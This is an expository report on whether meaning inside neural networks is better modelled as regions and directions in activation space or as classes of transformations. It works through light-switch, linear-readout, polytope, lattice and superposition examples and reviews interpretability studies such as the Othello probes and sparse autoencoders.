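# Meaning in neural networks: regions of activation space or equivalence classes of transformations

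## The two accounts and the terms they need

An artificial neural network is a program that uses long lists of numbers to compute an output from an input. A language model, for example, turns each word of a sentence into such a list, transforms the lists repeatedly and then predicts the next word. Training, not a programmer, determines the numbers in these lists. Since trained networks handle words and concepts with some skill, philosophers and computer scientists have asked what inside the network corresponds to the meaning of a word such as "red", "royal" or "not". One answer is a region, direction or surface in the space of possible lists. The other is a class of operations on the lists that all have the same effect.

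### Activations, layers and states

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a network as layers of simple units, or "neurons", joined by connections that each have a numerical weight. A unit multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and only the numbers the units compute vary from one input to the next. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for a given input.

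A layer with three units might produce the list (0.2, −1.5, 0.7), which one can picture as a point in three-dimensional space, with each number giving its position along one axis. Activation space, also called latent space, is the space of all possible activations at one site in the network, with one dimension for each number. Real layers often have thousands of units, so nobody can picture their activation spaces, but distance, angle and straight line keep their usual definitions there.

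Most language models today are transformers. They break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute an activation for every token at every layer, so a site is specified by both a token and a layer. Each token starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that is the same in every text, and the layers then refine that list with information from other tokens through attention. "Bank" therefore has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, but its activations differ in later layers. Where a word lies depends on the layer and the text. Under the stricter requirement in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), a claim that a network represents a feature as a direction is well defined only if it specifies the model, the site, the definition of the feature and the data.

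The state of a network is whatever it carries forward that determines how it responds to what comes next. In a recurrent network, an older design that takes in one item at a time, the state is a single list of numbers that serves as the network's memory. In a transformer, attention lets a later token draw on what the model computed for earlier tokens at each layer, so the activation at one token and one layer is only part of the state, though the literature often calls it a "hidden state". Experimental results about that activation may not hold for the whole state.

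A transformation, or operation, maps each state to a state. It can be a change in the world, such as somebody flipping a switch, or the map inside the network that tracks that change. *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (2026) starts from this distinction. Given a family of transformations on the states of the world, the question is whether a matching family acts on the features at some site in the network. If the network gives two situations the same activation, but a change in the world should send them to different activations, no map on activations can follow that change, because a map sends each point to only one point.

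### A switch and four operations

Suppose a network tracks whether a light switch is on or off as it receives a stream of commands, each one of four possible commands. The network's whole state is one number, which is +1 when the switch is on and −1 when it is off. Activation space is then a line, and the network uses two points on it.

| Operation | Starting from +1 (on) | Starting from −1 (off) | Formula |
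|---|---|---|---|
| leave | +1 | −1 | x → x |
| toggle | −1 | +1 | x → −x |
| set on | +1 | +1 | x → 0·x + 1 |
| set off | −1 | −1 | x → 0·x − 1 |

These four maps are the only ones from the two states to themselves. Each formula is an affine map, meaning a linear map followed by a fixed shift. For longer lists of numbers, the general form is h → Wh + b, where h is the list, W is a table of multipliers and b is the shift.

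"On" seems to be a region of the line, everything to the right of zero. The number alone is enough to tell whether the switch is on, even if a slightly noisy network computes 0.93 one time and 1.08 the next. "Toggle" seems to be an operation. The number after a toggle may be +1 or −1, so no region of the line corresponds to toggling, but the relation between the number before and the number after stays the same. "Set on" is harder to classify because it is an operation that always ends at the same place, so naming that place describes it completely.

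Both accounts can accommodate the example. In a language model, the word "toggle" produces its own activation at its own token, so a defender of locations can say that "toggle" has a place there, if not at the site that stores the switch's position. A defender of operations can say that "on" is shorthand for the result of "set on". Much of the dispute is about whether such translations are always possible and what they lose.

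### Equivalence classes

An equivalence class is a set of all the things that count as the same under an equivalence relation, which is a relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. "Born in the same month as" is an example. It is reflexive because everyone was born in the same month as themselves. It is symmetric because if Ann shares a birth month with Ben, then Ben shares one with Ann. It is transitive because if Ann shares a birth month with Ben, and Ben with Carla, then Ann shares one with Carla. The relation sorts people into at most twelve groups that never overlap, and each group is an equivalence class. "Born in the same year as" sorts the same people into different classes, so talk of an equivalence class means little until someone has stated the relation.

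Resemblance is not an equivalence relation, because it is not transitive. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, points out that he might resemble both his maternal grandfather and his paternal grandmother although those two do not resemble each other. Closeness in activation space is not transitive either, since a chain of points, each near the next, can lead from one end of the space to the other. A region with a definite boundary therefore needs something more than closeness, for instance a set of fixed reference points. Except for ties, being nearest to the same reference point is an equivalence relation. In psychology, prototype theory uses the average member of each category as the reference point, so an animal counts as a cat if it is more similar to the average cat than to the average of any other category.

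Both accounts involve equivalence classes. All the activations that count as "on" form one, but on the operation account the members are maps. For example, x → −x and x → −x³ both send +1 to −1 and −1 to +1. As long as the state is always +1 or −1, nothing in the network's behaviour can distinguish them, and both belong to the class "toggle". Starting from 2, however, they give −2 and −8. A definition of "the same effect" must therefore specify over which states the effects must agree, and whether agreement means the same resulting state or only the same outputs from then on.

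Related work also uses the phrase in other ways. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) defines an equivalence class of encoders, the parts of networks that turn inputs into activations. The class contains encoders whose results, after projection onto a shared surface, stay the same under a given class of transformations. This definition describes when different networks agree, and it does not support the idea that a word's meaning is an operation.

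### The accounts in one sentence each

On the location account, a fixed part of the activation space at a given site (a region, direction or surface) models a content, and an input has that content for the network to the extent that its activation lies in or along that part.

The operation account models a content as a class of transformations of the network's states. Two transformations belong to the same class if and only if they have the same effect on every state in a specified set.

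The word "models" is deliberately weaker than "is", since either account could be the better description of a network without being the whole truth about meaning. In practice, the two accounts also sometimes pick out the same thing. Lee and colleagues recall the best-known finding about word embeddings, that the list for "queen" is roughly the list for "king" plus a fixed vector v, and that the same v leads roughly from "man" to "woman". Since v gives a direction in activation space and adding v is a transformation, the finding fits both accounts and cannot by itself settle which is better.

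### Three questions that run together

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. The vehicle of a road sign is a painted metal plate, and its content is that the speed limit is 50. In a network, the vehicle is the internal structure that represents something, and the content is what it represents. Given this distinction, the question "What is meaning in a neural network?" becomes three questions.

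The vehicle question is which internal structure does the representing. For the switch, the candidates are the number +1 and the map that sends every state to +1. Millière and Buckner describe a vehicle as an internal state or activation pattern. This usual way of speaking favours locations, but a vehicle need not be a location, because a map that the network carries out is as much a part of its workings as a number that it stores.

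The sameness question is when two vehicles have the same content. Do 0.93 and 1.08 both mean "on"? Do x → −x and x → −x³ both mean "toggle"? If a second network codes on as 0 and off as 1, do its states have the same contents as the first network's? The answer has to come from the vehicles' effects on the operation account, and from geometry on the location account, which also needs a rule for matching one network's geometry to another's.

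The grounding question is what makes a vehicle represent anything, for example why +1 is about the switch rather than the lamp that the switch controls, or nothing. Millière and Buckner report that naturalistic theories of content have converged on two conditions: the vehicle must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information. A theory must also allow for error, as when a bee triggers a frog's fly-detecting state. Being a point in space or a map is not enough to meet these conditions.

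The dispute between locations and operations is mainly about the vehicle question and the sameness question, but the use condition makes the two accounts a little harder to separate. If what a system does with a state helps to fix the state's content, then the downstream transformations matter to what the state means, even if the state is the vehicle.

Confusing the questions leads to bad inferences. Suppose an experimenter trains a probe, a small model that predicts a property from an activation, to tell "on" from "off", and the probe succeeds. This shows that information about the switch is available at that site, but not that the meaning of "on" is a region. The network may not use the information, which bears on grounding. Even if it does, the result leaves open whether the best account of the vehicle is the region or the operation that put the activation there.

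Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, divide the questions slightly differently from this report. They distinguish how meanings are assigned to mathematical structures, under what conditions those structures really stand for something, and what grounds that relation. Their theory covers only the first question. This report includes the other two in the grounding question.

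### Where the opposition comes from

No single work sets the two accounts against each other in this form, so this report draws the contrast from several literatures in which researchers mostly argue against different views. The philosophical precedent for treating meanings as regions is Paul Churchland's state-space semantics, while the precedent for treating them as operations is dynamic semantics, a branch of formal semantics that treats the meaning of a sentence as the change it makes to a body of information. Interpretability research, which studies what networks learn and how they compute, provides measurements relevant to both accounts.

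Otsuka sorts theories of concepts into four approaches, and these standard divisions don't match the one between regions and transformations well. Abstractionism arranges concepts in a hierarchy from specific to general. The similarity approach treats them as clusters in a space with a distance, and the functional approach leads to curved surfaces. The location account can draw on either of these. The invariance approach involves transformations, but it treats the concept as what they leave unchanged, not as the transformation itself.

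The location account is the default in interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the linear representation hypothesis first among the field's core hypotheses. In its popular form, the hypothesis is that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They criticize many of these papers for assuming the hypothesis to justify a method, and its popularity is poor evidence that it is true. But that popularity does explain why the recent dissenters all present themselves as correcting a static picture.

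Three papers from 2026 raise part of the question. In February, Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, criticized the assumption that meaning is a static property of internal representations that can be found by measuring closeness in a high-dimensional space. Li argues that a convenient coordinate system does not by itself identify meaning, and proposes instead a "causal quotient", which groups observations that a limited agent cannot tell apart by cause and effect. Because the quotient groups observations, Li rejects static geometry but does not define meaning as classes of operations. Li also argues from the energy that computation requires. That argument is speculative, but the objection to geometry can hold without it.

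Hu, Niu and Varma (July 2026) stay closer to the measurements in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*. They object that the dominant view treats a concept as a stable geometric object, although concepts always appear in some context and contexts move them. To measure this displacement, they took the difference between a word's activation in a neutral prompt ("Thinking of the following concept") and its activation in a prompt about, say, the word's sensory properties. They found that the displacement varies from word to word in an orderly way, and conclude that one should describe a concept "not only by where it is, but by how it moves". This displacement is not yet an operation in the sense defined above, because the measurements give only one displacement from one starting point for each word and leave open what the same context would do to any other state.

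Giunti and Garavaglia's paper, from October, is philosophy and formal semantics, with no experiments. They call the vectors in a network "transformee concepts" and reserve "transforming concepts" for maps whose action on numbers goes together with an action on properties. They interpret both the vectors and the maps, though only the vectors refer to objects. They therefore answer "both" to the vehicle question, and they leave open what would make either interpretation correct.

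## Meaning as a region of activation space

### Churchland's state-space semantics

Paul Churchland's state-space semantics is a connectionist theory of mental content, meaning it models the mind as a network of simple units. *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA, 2026) summarises the version in his book *Plato's Camera* (2012). As a network learns, it builds a many-dimensional map of how the things it responds to resemble and differ from one another. A concept is a dense region of this map and also an attractor, a place toward which the states of a system tend to move. Strictly, only a system that updates its state repeatedly has attractors, so the term fits a recurrent network better than a single pass through an image classifier.

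Bickle, Mandik and Landreth (2019), in *Supplement to The Philosophy of Neuroscience*, adapt a figure from Churchland's 1989 work in which an irregular surface divides a three-dimensional state space into two regions, one for each of two concepts. Each concept is the whole region on its side of the surface, and its prototype is the region's centre point or a smaller volume within it.

Churchland also used lines and loops. In *Paul M. Churchland end (IV)*, an online copy of one of his texts, he considers a galloping cat, whose changing joint angles trace a closed loop through a space with one dimension for each angle. Coordinating the legs then means keeping the current state on that loop. The loop is a fixed part of the space, so the location account can include it. But a cat that ran through the same postures in reverse would trace the same loop without galloping forwards, so a description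 of the gallop must give the order of the states as well as their location.

*Empiricism and State Space Semantics* (2012) describes the theory as both holistic and prototype-based. A region gets its content from its relations to the other regions, much as one can identify a town on an unlabelled map from its distances to other towns. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this makes it hard to say when two different networks have the same content.

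### Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces

Churchland's regions can have almost any shape. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors added a constraint on shape that yields a testable prediction. His *Conceptual Spaces* (2000) distinguishes conceptual representations from symbolic and subconceptual ones. The dimensions of a conceptual space are qualities that a person could name, such as hue or pitch, and dimensions that always occur together form a domain. An activation space is therefore not automatically a conceptual space, because its axes are the outputs of individual units and may not correspond to any single quality.

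Hernández-Conde's *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces* describes a general framework in which points represent objects, regions represent concepts, and more similar objects lie closer together. According to *Reasoning about Categories in Conceptual Spaces*, similarity may fall exponentially with distance rather than in proportion to it.

Gärdenfors requires a natural property to be a convex region of a domain. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points lies entirely within it, so a disc is convex but a crescent is not. In *Convexity is a testable prediction in the theory of conceptual spaces*, Gärdenfors uses apples to correct a misreading of this claim. An apple's outline is not convex, but the claim is about the space of possible shapes. If two shapes are both apple shapes, any shape between them should be one too.

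One way to obtain convex regions is to choose a set of prototypes and assign every point to the nearest one. These regions, called Voronoi cells, are always convex if distance is Euclidean (straight-line). Someone who remembers only the prototypes can reconstruct all the boundaries.

Gärdenfors distinguishes convex regions from Voronoi cells. "Long" and "heavy" correspond to convex stretches of a dimension but have no prototypes, and a Voronoi cell may not be convex under non-Euclidean measures of distance. He also grants Hernández-Conde that prototype theory alone predicts only star-shaped regions, in which the straight line from the centre to any member stays inside the region. A five-pointed star meets this condition but is not convex. Gärdenfors keeps the stronger claim, that the regions are convex, as an empirical hypothesis, and remarks that the criterion would have no empirical content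 if it were guaranteed to work. The criterion is guaranteed to work at one site in a neural network.

### The argument from similarity

Much of the appeal of both theories comes from an argument that one can set out in four steps:

1. Training gives similar activations to inputs that call for similar responses.
2. Later layers map nearby activations to nearby outputs.
3. What a network has learned about some activations therefore carries over to new ones that fall close by, which explains generalisation. Activations in the middle of a group are far from the boundary, which explains why typical cases are easier than atypical ones.
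4. Since position explains both, a region of the space is the best model of a content.

The first step is an empirical claim with fair support. Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (*SEMASIA*, 2026) ran eight sets of images through 1,697 pretrained vision models and collected activations from the last layer before the part that produces the labels. They report prototype-like clusters across models and datasets. In the model they plot in detail, flowers from different datasets lie close together, and one axis separates felines from dogs and bears. Projecting activations onto a few dimensions distorts distances, so these plots are better evidence of which concepts are neighbours than of the shapes of regions.

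The second step is true but weak. A typical network is a continuous function, so a small enough change in an activation makes only a small change in the output. How small the change must be depends on the weights, and near a decision boundary a tiny change can alter the predicted class.

Otsuka cites the finding that people classify atypical members of a category, such as eels among fish, more slowly and less reliably than typical ones, such as trout. Prototype theory attributes this to the atypical members' distance from the prototype, and the related exemplar theory to their distance from an actual representative instance. Whether a neural network shows the same pattern depends on how its later layers use distance, and a standard classifier doesn't use it the way these theories do.

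The last step is an inference to the best explanation, and that explanation depends partly on how later layers process activations. If later layers mapped neighbouring activations to unrelated outputs, nearness would explain nothing. The argument therefore supports regions whose activations are processed similarly by later layers, but it leaves open whether nearness or similar processing is more basic.

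### Why a linear readout produces convex regions

The last step in most classifiers is a linear readout. Each class k has a list of weights w_k and a number b_k, called its bias. The score of class k for an activation h is w_k·h + b_k, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. A language model scores possible next tokens this way, with one class for each token.

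Class k wins where its score is at least as high as that of every other class j:

(w_k − w_j)·h + b_k − b_j ≥ 0 for every j.

For a single j, this inequality describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Half-spaces are convex. If two points h and h′ satisfy the inequality, written as a·h + c ≥ 0, then any point between them has the form t·h + (1 − t)·h′, with t between 0 and 1. At that point, the left side equals t(a·h + c) + (1 − t)(a·h′ + c), which cannot be negative because neither term is. The region for class k is the overlap of the half-spaces for every other class, and an overlap of convex sets is convex.

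For example, suppose there are three classes in two dimensions, with h = (x, y), and the scores are x for "cat", y for "dog" and 1 − x − y for "truck". Then "cat" scores highest where x ≥ y and 2x + y ≥ 1, "dog" where y ≥ x and x + 2y ≥ 1, and "truck" where 2x + y ≤ 1 and x + 2y ≤ 1. These regions are three wedges that meet at (1/3, 1/3), where all the scores are equal.

| Activation | Cat | Dog | Truck | Winner |
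|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | −2 | cat |
| (2, −2) | 2 | −2 | 1 | cat |
| (2, −0.5) | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | cat |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | −1 | dog |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 3 | truck |

The third activation is halfway between the first two, so convexity guarantees that it is also classified as a cat. Confidence matches typicality less well. Softmax gives "cat" a probability of about 0.58 at (1, 0) and more than 0.999 at (10, 0), even if all the cats in the training data lie near (1, 0). The probability keeps rising as an activation moves away from the boundary, although typicality should eventually fall as the activation gets farther from the prototype.

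Classification by the nearest prototype is a special case of a linear readout. If p_k is the prototype of class k, the condition |h − p_k|² ≤ |h − p_j|² simplifies to the inequality above with w_k = 2p_k and b_k = −|p_k|². A linear readout does not always classify by the nearest prototype, because training sets the biases separately and the weights of a class need not resemble a typical member. If the bias of "truck" were −4 instead of 1, the point (−1, −1), whose coordinates are the weights for "truck", would fall outside the truck region. *Visual Language Hypothesis* (Li, 2026) calls the regions "Voronoi-type" and describes the earlier layers as deforming the space of images until such simple regions suffice.

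This derivation assumes nothing about training, so an untrained network also has convex class regions at the readout. By Gärdenfors's own standard, their convexity has no empirical content. It also does not carry over to earlier points in the network. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that the region for a class in input space is a union of flat-sided pieces, and that two layers are enough to produce regions with disconnected parts. For example, the pictures classified as cats could form several separate regions in the space of all possible pictures.

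The informative tests are therefore at earlier layers. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, measured convexity across the layers of networks for images, audio, human activity, text and medical images. They found approximate convexity in all these domains, and generally more of it after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Some of that increase is unsurprising, since training for a linear readout pushes the activations for each label into one convex cell. They also found evidence that convexity before fine-tuning predicts performance afterwards, which is more informative because the network has not yet trained on the task when that convexity is measured.

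### The polytope lens

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, looked for regions in how hidden layers compute. They were dissatisfied with both single units and directions as the basic elements of a network's representations. Units often respond to unrelated things. For example, one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. As for directions, when Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. Scaling should not change what an activation represents if its direction carries the content and its length only the strength.

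Black and colleagues' alternative begins with ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit with this function is either on or off, and in the first layer a flat boundary separates the inputs that turn it on from those that do not. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the layers only multiply and add, so together they apply a single affine map. A polytope here is the flat-sided convex region of all activations that produce the same pattern. Black and colleagues write the pattern as a string of ones and zeros, which they call a spline code.

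A network with one input and two such units can compute f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1). It has three regions:

| Region | Spline code | Affine map | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0 | 00 | x → 0 | 0 |
| x between 0 and 1 | 10 | x → x | 1 |
| x above 1 | 11 | x → 2 − x | −1 |

The code 01 never occurs, because no number is both below 0 and above 1. Two points in the same region can have different outputs, as f(0.2) = 0.2 and f(0.8) = 0.8, and points in different regions can have the same output, as f(0.5) and f(1.5) are both 0.5. The network applies the same map to all the numbers between 0 and 1, so an operation defines this region.

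This result brings the location account closer to the operation account, but they still differ because the members of the region are states, whereas the operation account groups maps. Geometry and operations can also group the states differently. Suppose a third unit changes the function to g(x) = f(x) + ReLU(x − 2). Above 2, the output is (2 − x) + (x − 2) = 0, the same as below 0. If we group states by operation, −3 and 5 are in the same class, and everything between 0 and 2 is outside it. That class is neither convex nor connected. A defender of the location account can say that there are two regions with the same effect, or can count them as one because they have the same effect, but the second answer gives up the idea that nearness determines sameness of content.

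A large network has too many polytopes for each to be a concept, since their number can grow exponentially with the number of units. Black and colleagues suggest that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar maps. Polytopes that share a boundary differ in the state of only one unit, so their maps should be similar unless some weights are unusually large.

Black and colleagues tested three predictions on InceptionV1 and versions of the language model GPT-2. The first was that an ambiguous direction passes through several regions with one meaning each. They grouped similar activations with a clustering algorithm and inspected the examples in each group. Most groups had a single recognisable theme, such as a type of animal in InceptionV1 or strings of DNA in GPT-2. Clustering the spline codes also put related examples together, such as "http" with "https", or different expressions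 for patients in medical trials. These results show that similar examples lie close together, which the argument from similarity also requires, but they do not show that any particular ambiguous direction divides into clear regions. They also extracted 64 directions from one layer of GPT-2 by a standard factorisation method. Most of these directions had a single meaning too, so well-chosen directions did about as well as regions in this test.

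The second prediction was that a network places more polytope boundaries between different classes than within one class. For pairs of images, the researchers counted the units that differed in their on-off state and divided by the distance between the activations. In the trained image network, boundaries were denser between images of different classes, and the difference grew toward the output. An untrained network did not show this pattern. The effect was small but statistically clear. Because the measure corrects for distance, this result is better evidence than the clusters that the boundaries themselves are related to meaning.

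The third prediction, that lengthening an activation changes the predicted class where it crosses many boundaries, held only in part. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the activation and the origin, but the class often changed much farther out, where boundaries were sparse. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the approach was worthwhile, because under it a direction may have a stable meaning only locally.

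For language models, the lens is also at best an approximation, less exact than it is for ReLU networks. GPT-2 uses a smooth variant of ReLU, and attention does not divide the space into regions with one affine map each. Transformers also rescale activations to a roughly standard length before the next computation, which removes much of the effect of length that motivated the lens. If every boundary passed through the origin, the polytopes would be cones, and an activation's direction alone would determine which one it fell in. Lee and colleagues counted a growing number of papers on linear representations, which suggests that interpretability researchers have since worked mostly with directions.

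### The lattice representation hypothesis

Directions can also define regions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026, ICLR) assigns each attribute m, such as "can fly", a direction d_m and a threshold τ_m. An object with activation v has the attribute if v·d_m ≥ τ_m, which is again a half-space. A concept is the overlap of the half-spaces for its attributes, so "bird of prey" is the overlap of "can fly" and "can hunt". Each added attribute shrinks the region, and the region for a specific concept lies inside the region for a more general one. The cells of a single Voronoi partition cannot nest this way because they do not overlap, so "eagle" and "bird" could not both be cells.

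Xiong connects these regions to formal concept analysis, a mathematical theory in which a concept is a set of objects together with exactly the attributes they all share. These concepts form a lattice, so any two have a meet, the most general concept that falls under both, and a join, the most specific concept that covers both. The meet is simply the overlap of two regions, but the join is harder to represent geometrically because the union of two convex regions is usually not convex. For example, the union of the half-planes x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 contains (−3, 1) and (1, −3) but not their midpoint, (−1, −1). Xiong approximates the join with a larger convex cone.

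Xiong proves that attribute directions with thresholds always generate a lattice. But the proof needs only a table of which objects have which attributes, and any such table, even one filled in at random, generates a lattice. Experiments must determine whether the lattice in a language model matches human concepts.

Xiong took five domains from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of kinds. The smallest domain had 1,009 events and the largest had 7,704 plants. Xiong used GPT-4o to propose attributes and mark which objects had them, then averaged the last-layer activations for each object's synonyms in LLaMA 3.1 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B, and fitted a direction and a threshold to each attribute. Xiong first tested whether these half-spaces recover the objects' attributes, and then whether the resulting profiles recover WordNet's hierarchy. The scores below are F1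 scores, which combine the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of true cases found, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each range covers all three models.

| Test | Half-spaces | Baseline from averages | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes of animals, plants and food | 78.2–83.2 | 50.1–68.1 | 45.0–47.5 |
| Attributes of events and cognition | 69.7–75.4 | 52.2–68.4 | 47.8–50.1 |
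| Hierarchy of animals, plants and food | 57.1–77.1 | 50.6–66.7 | 33.3–50.6 |
| Hierarchy of events and cognition | 61.1–69.6 | 52.6–59.1 | 48.8–50.2 |

The attribute results are good evidence that one flat boundary per attribute captures much of the information. The hierarchy results are weaker. Xiong writes that the method outperforms the baselines in every domain, but for Mistral on plants it scores 57.1 against 60.5 for the baseline built from averages. In both tests, another language model supplied the answers about attributes, and the fitted directions are probes, so they do not show that the models use the information.

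Xiong also tested meets and joins on 200 pairs of concepts per domain, and the method ranked the correct answers higher than either baseline did. The examples for joins look right. For "dog" and "wolf", the top candidates include "predator" and "canine". But for the meet of "horse" and "zebra", they include "pony" and "stallion", even though no pony is a zebra. A list of close neighbours would look much the same, so such examples are weak evidence that the model represents overlap.

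### "Not", "every" and "toggle"

Xiong suggests that negation corresponds to crossing the threshold boundary for an attribute. With one attribute, this gives another convex region, since whatever cannot fly lies in the opposite half-space. With two attributes, the result is no longer convex. Whatever is not a bird of prey either cannot fly or cannot hunt, and the union of those two half-spaces has a gap like the one at (−1, −1). "Not a bird of prey" still has a region, but "not" by itself doesn't, because it gives different regions when applied to "can fly" and "can hunt". In each case it maps a region to everything outside it, which is why some theories treat "not", and adjectives too, as operators.

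"Every" involves a relation between regions. "Every eagle is a bird" is true if the region for "eagle" lies inside the region for "bird", and neither region is the meaning of "every". Xiong's measure of inclusion is also relational. It takes the attribute profiles of two concepts and gives a higher score the more strongly the first concept has the attributes prominent in the second. One could construct a larger space whose points are pairs of regions, and identify "every" with the pairs in which the first region lies inside the second. "Every" would then have a location, but outside the activation space that contains the regions for "eagle" and "bird", and someone would still have to find a place in a network where activations have the structure of this larger space.

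In the light-switch example, someone who identifies meaning with location had to place "toggle" at its own token. Black and colleagues did find clusters in GPT-2 that correspond to specific tokens. But suppose two networks compute the same activation for "toggle", and the later layers reverse the switch in one network and leave it alone in the other. The word has the same location in both, but only the first network handles it correctly. A similar problem would arise for "cat" if the labels were exchanged at the readout, so it isn't unique to words for operations. The region for "cat" would still group the cats together, though. The region for "toggle" groups only occurrences of a command, and its position doesn't determine whether the network reverses the switch or leaves it alone.

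## Directions and curved surfaces instead of regions

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent features as directions, where a feature is any concept or relation that researchers try to measure or change inside a network. Lee and colleagues trace current use of the hypothesis to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues.

In 2024 Smith distinguished a strong reading of this proposal, on which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak reading, on which some of them are. One counterexample refutes the strong hypothesis, but no counterexample refutes the weak one, because its defenders can reply that they never claimed that particular feature was linear. Positive results don't help the weak hypothesis much either, since finding a direction for gender in one model is little evidence that another model represents sentiment as a direction.

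Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to test one feature at a time, and to separate how a representation forms from how the network uses it. At a given site, a feature is linearly represented if some affine map predicts it from the activation h with an average error below a stated tolerance. The network uses that representation if changing it in a specified way produces the corresponding change in the output. A probe can establish that a feature is linearly represented, but not that the network uses the representation.

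### Degrees and sums

A direction can measure how strongly a feature is present, while a region with a boundary gives only a yes or no. If w is the direction for positive sentiment and h is the activation vector, w·h might be 0.3 for a lukewarm film review and 2.1 for an enthusiastic one. Xiong obtained regions from directions by adding a threshold, which turns a direction into a half-space. If both reviews exceed the threshold, the half-space alone does not distinguish them.

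Directions can also be added together. In the version that Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, use, an activation is approximately a weighted sum:

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d

Here ρ₁(x) is the degree to which input x has the first feature, and w₁ is that feature's direction. A French text about a dog would then have an activation close to the sum of the "French" direction, the "dog" direction and the directions for its other features. If features were regions instead, we could tell that the text is French and about a dog because its activation lies in both regions, but we would have no rule for constructing that activation from its parts.

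If all the directions are perpendicular, each reading recovers its feature exactly. But a space has only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions, and a language model probably needs many more features than that. The usual proposal is superposition, in which the directions are not all perpendicular and so interfere with each other. For example, three directions of length 1 can lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the two negative readings to 0, their correct value. If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so each active feature appears at half its strength.

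Superposition therefore works best when few features are active at once. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculates how many dimensions are enough to read k active features out of m possible ones when the directions are random. The number grows in proportion to k log m if the readout only has to succeed with high probability on a given combination of features, and roughly as k² if it has to succeed on every possible combination.

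### The Othello board

One of the best-known results in favour of the hypothesis comes from a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a small GPT model trained on records of Othello, a board game in which two players place and flip black and white discs. They fitted linear probes to the model's activations to test whether they encoded the state of the board. According to Lee and colleagues, probes for whether a disc was black or white were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to about 99% when Nanda and colleagues instead used probes for whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

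The same activations could give both results. Let m be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m and t are equal, so black corresponds to the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white to (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs have the midpoint (0, 0). If a straight line separated black from white, this midpoint would have to lie on both sides of it, which is impossible. So no direction in this plane represents colour, even though m and t together determine it.

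A failed linear probe may therefore mean that the researchers chose the wrong feature. This also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because someone can keep redefining the feature until a probe succeeds. In Othello the redefinition was reasonable, since which moves are legal depends on whose turn it is. The new feature also involves an operation, because a disc that nobody flips still switches between "mine" and "yours" after every move. Its reading has to reverse sign each time, like the toggled light switch. We can use the direction to interpret the sign at each move, but not to explain how the network computes it.

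Lee and colleagues list similar evidence for sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, and the latitude and longitude of places. Both probes and interventions tend to work best in the middle layers. But the theoretical arguments for linear structure apply only to the last layer, where the softmax readout favours it. Nobody has explained this mismatch, and a proof about the last layer does not justify using a linear method in the middle layers.

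### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the features that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that looks for features without labels. It learns a long list of directions, called a dictionary, and reconstructs each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. In 2024, Huben and colleagues used one to find interpretable directions in the language model Pythia-70M, including one for words that begin with "w". Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it steered the model's text toward the bridge. This intervention is better evidence than just labeling the direction, because it shows that the direction affects the output.

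Sparse autoencoders return directions whatever the true geometry is, so finding directions does not confirm the strong hypothesis. Checking whether different autoencoders find the same directions is a more informative test. Earlier studies were discouraging because autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values learned different features, and those with larger dictionaries often split broad features into narrow ones.

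Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that this instability is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features, which they call atoms. They assume that every representation is exactly a sum of at most K atomic directions with non-negative weights. They prove that if the data contain varied enough combinations of atoms, any smaller dictionary that still describes every representation exactly must use at least 2K directions for some inputs. They also prove that, under further conditions, larger autoencoders recover more of the atoms, starting with the most common, so features in a small dictionary should reappear in larger ones.

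They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary. Between dictionaries trained on different data, 26–59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, at most 15% matched, with a median of 1%.

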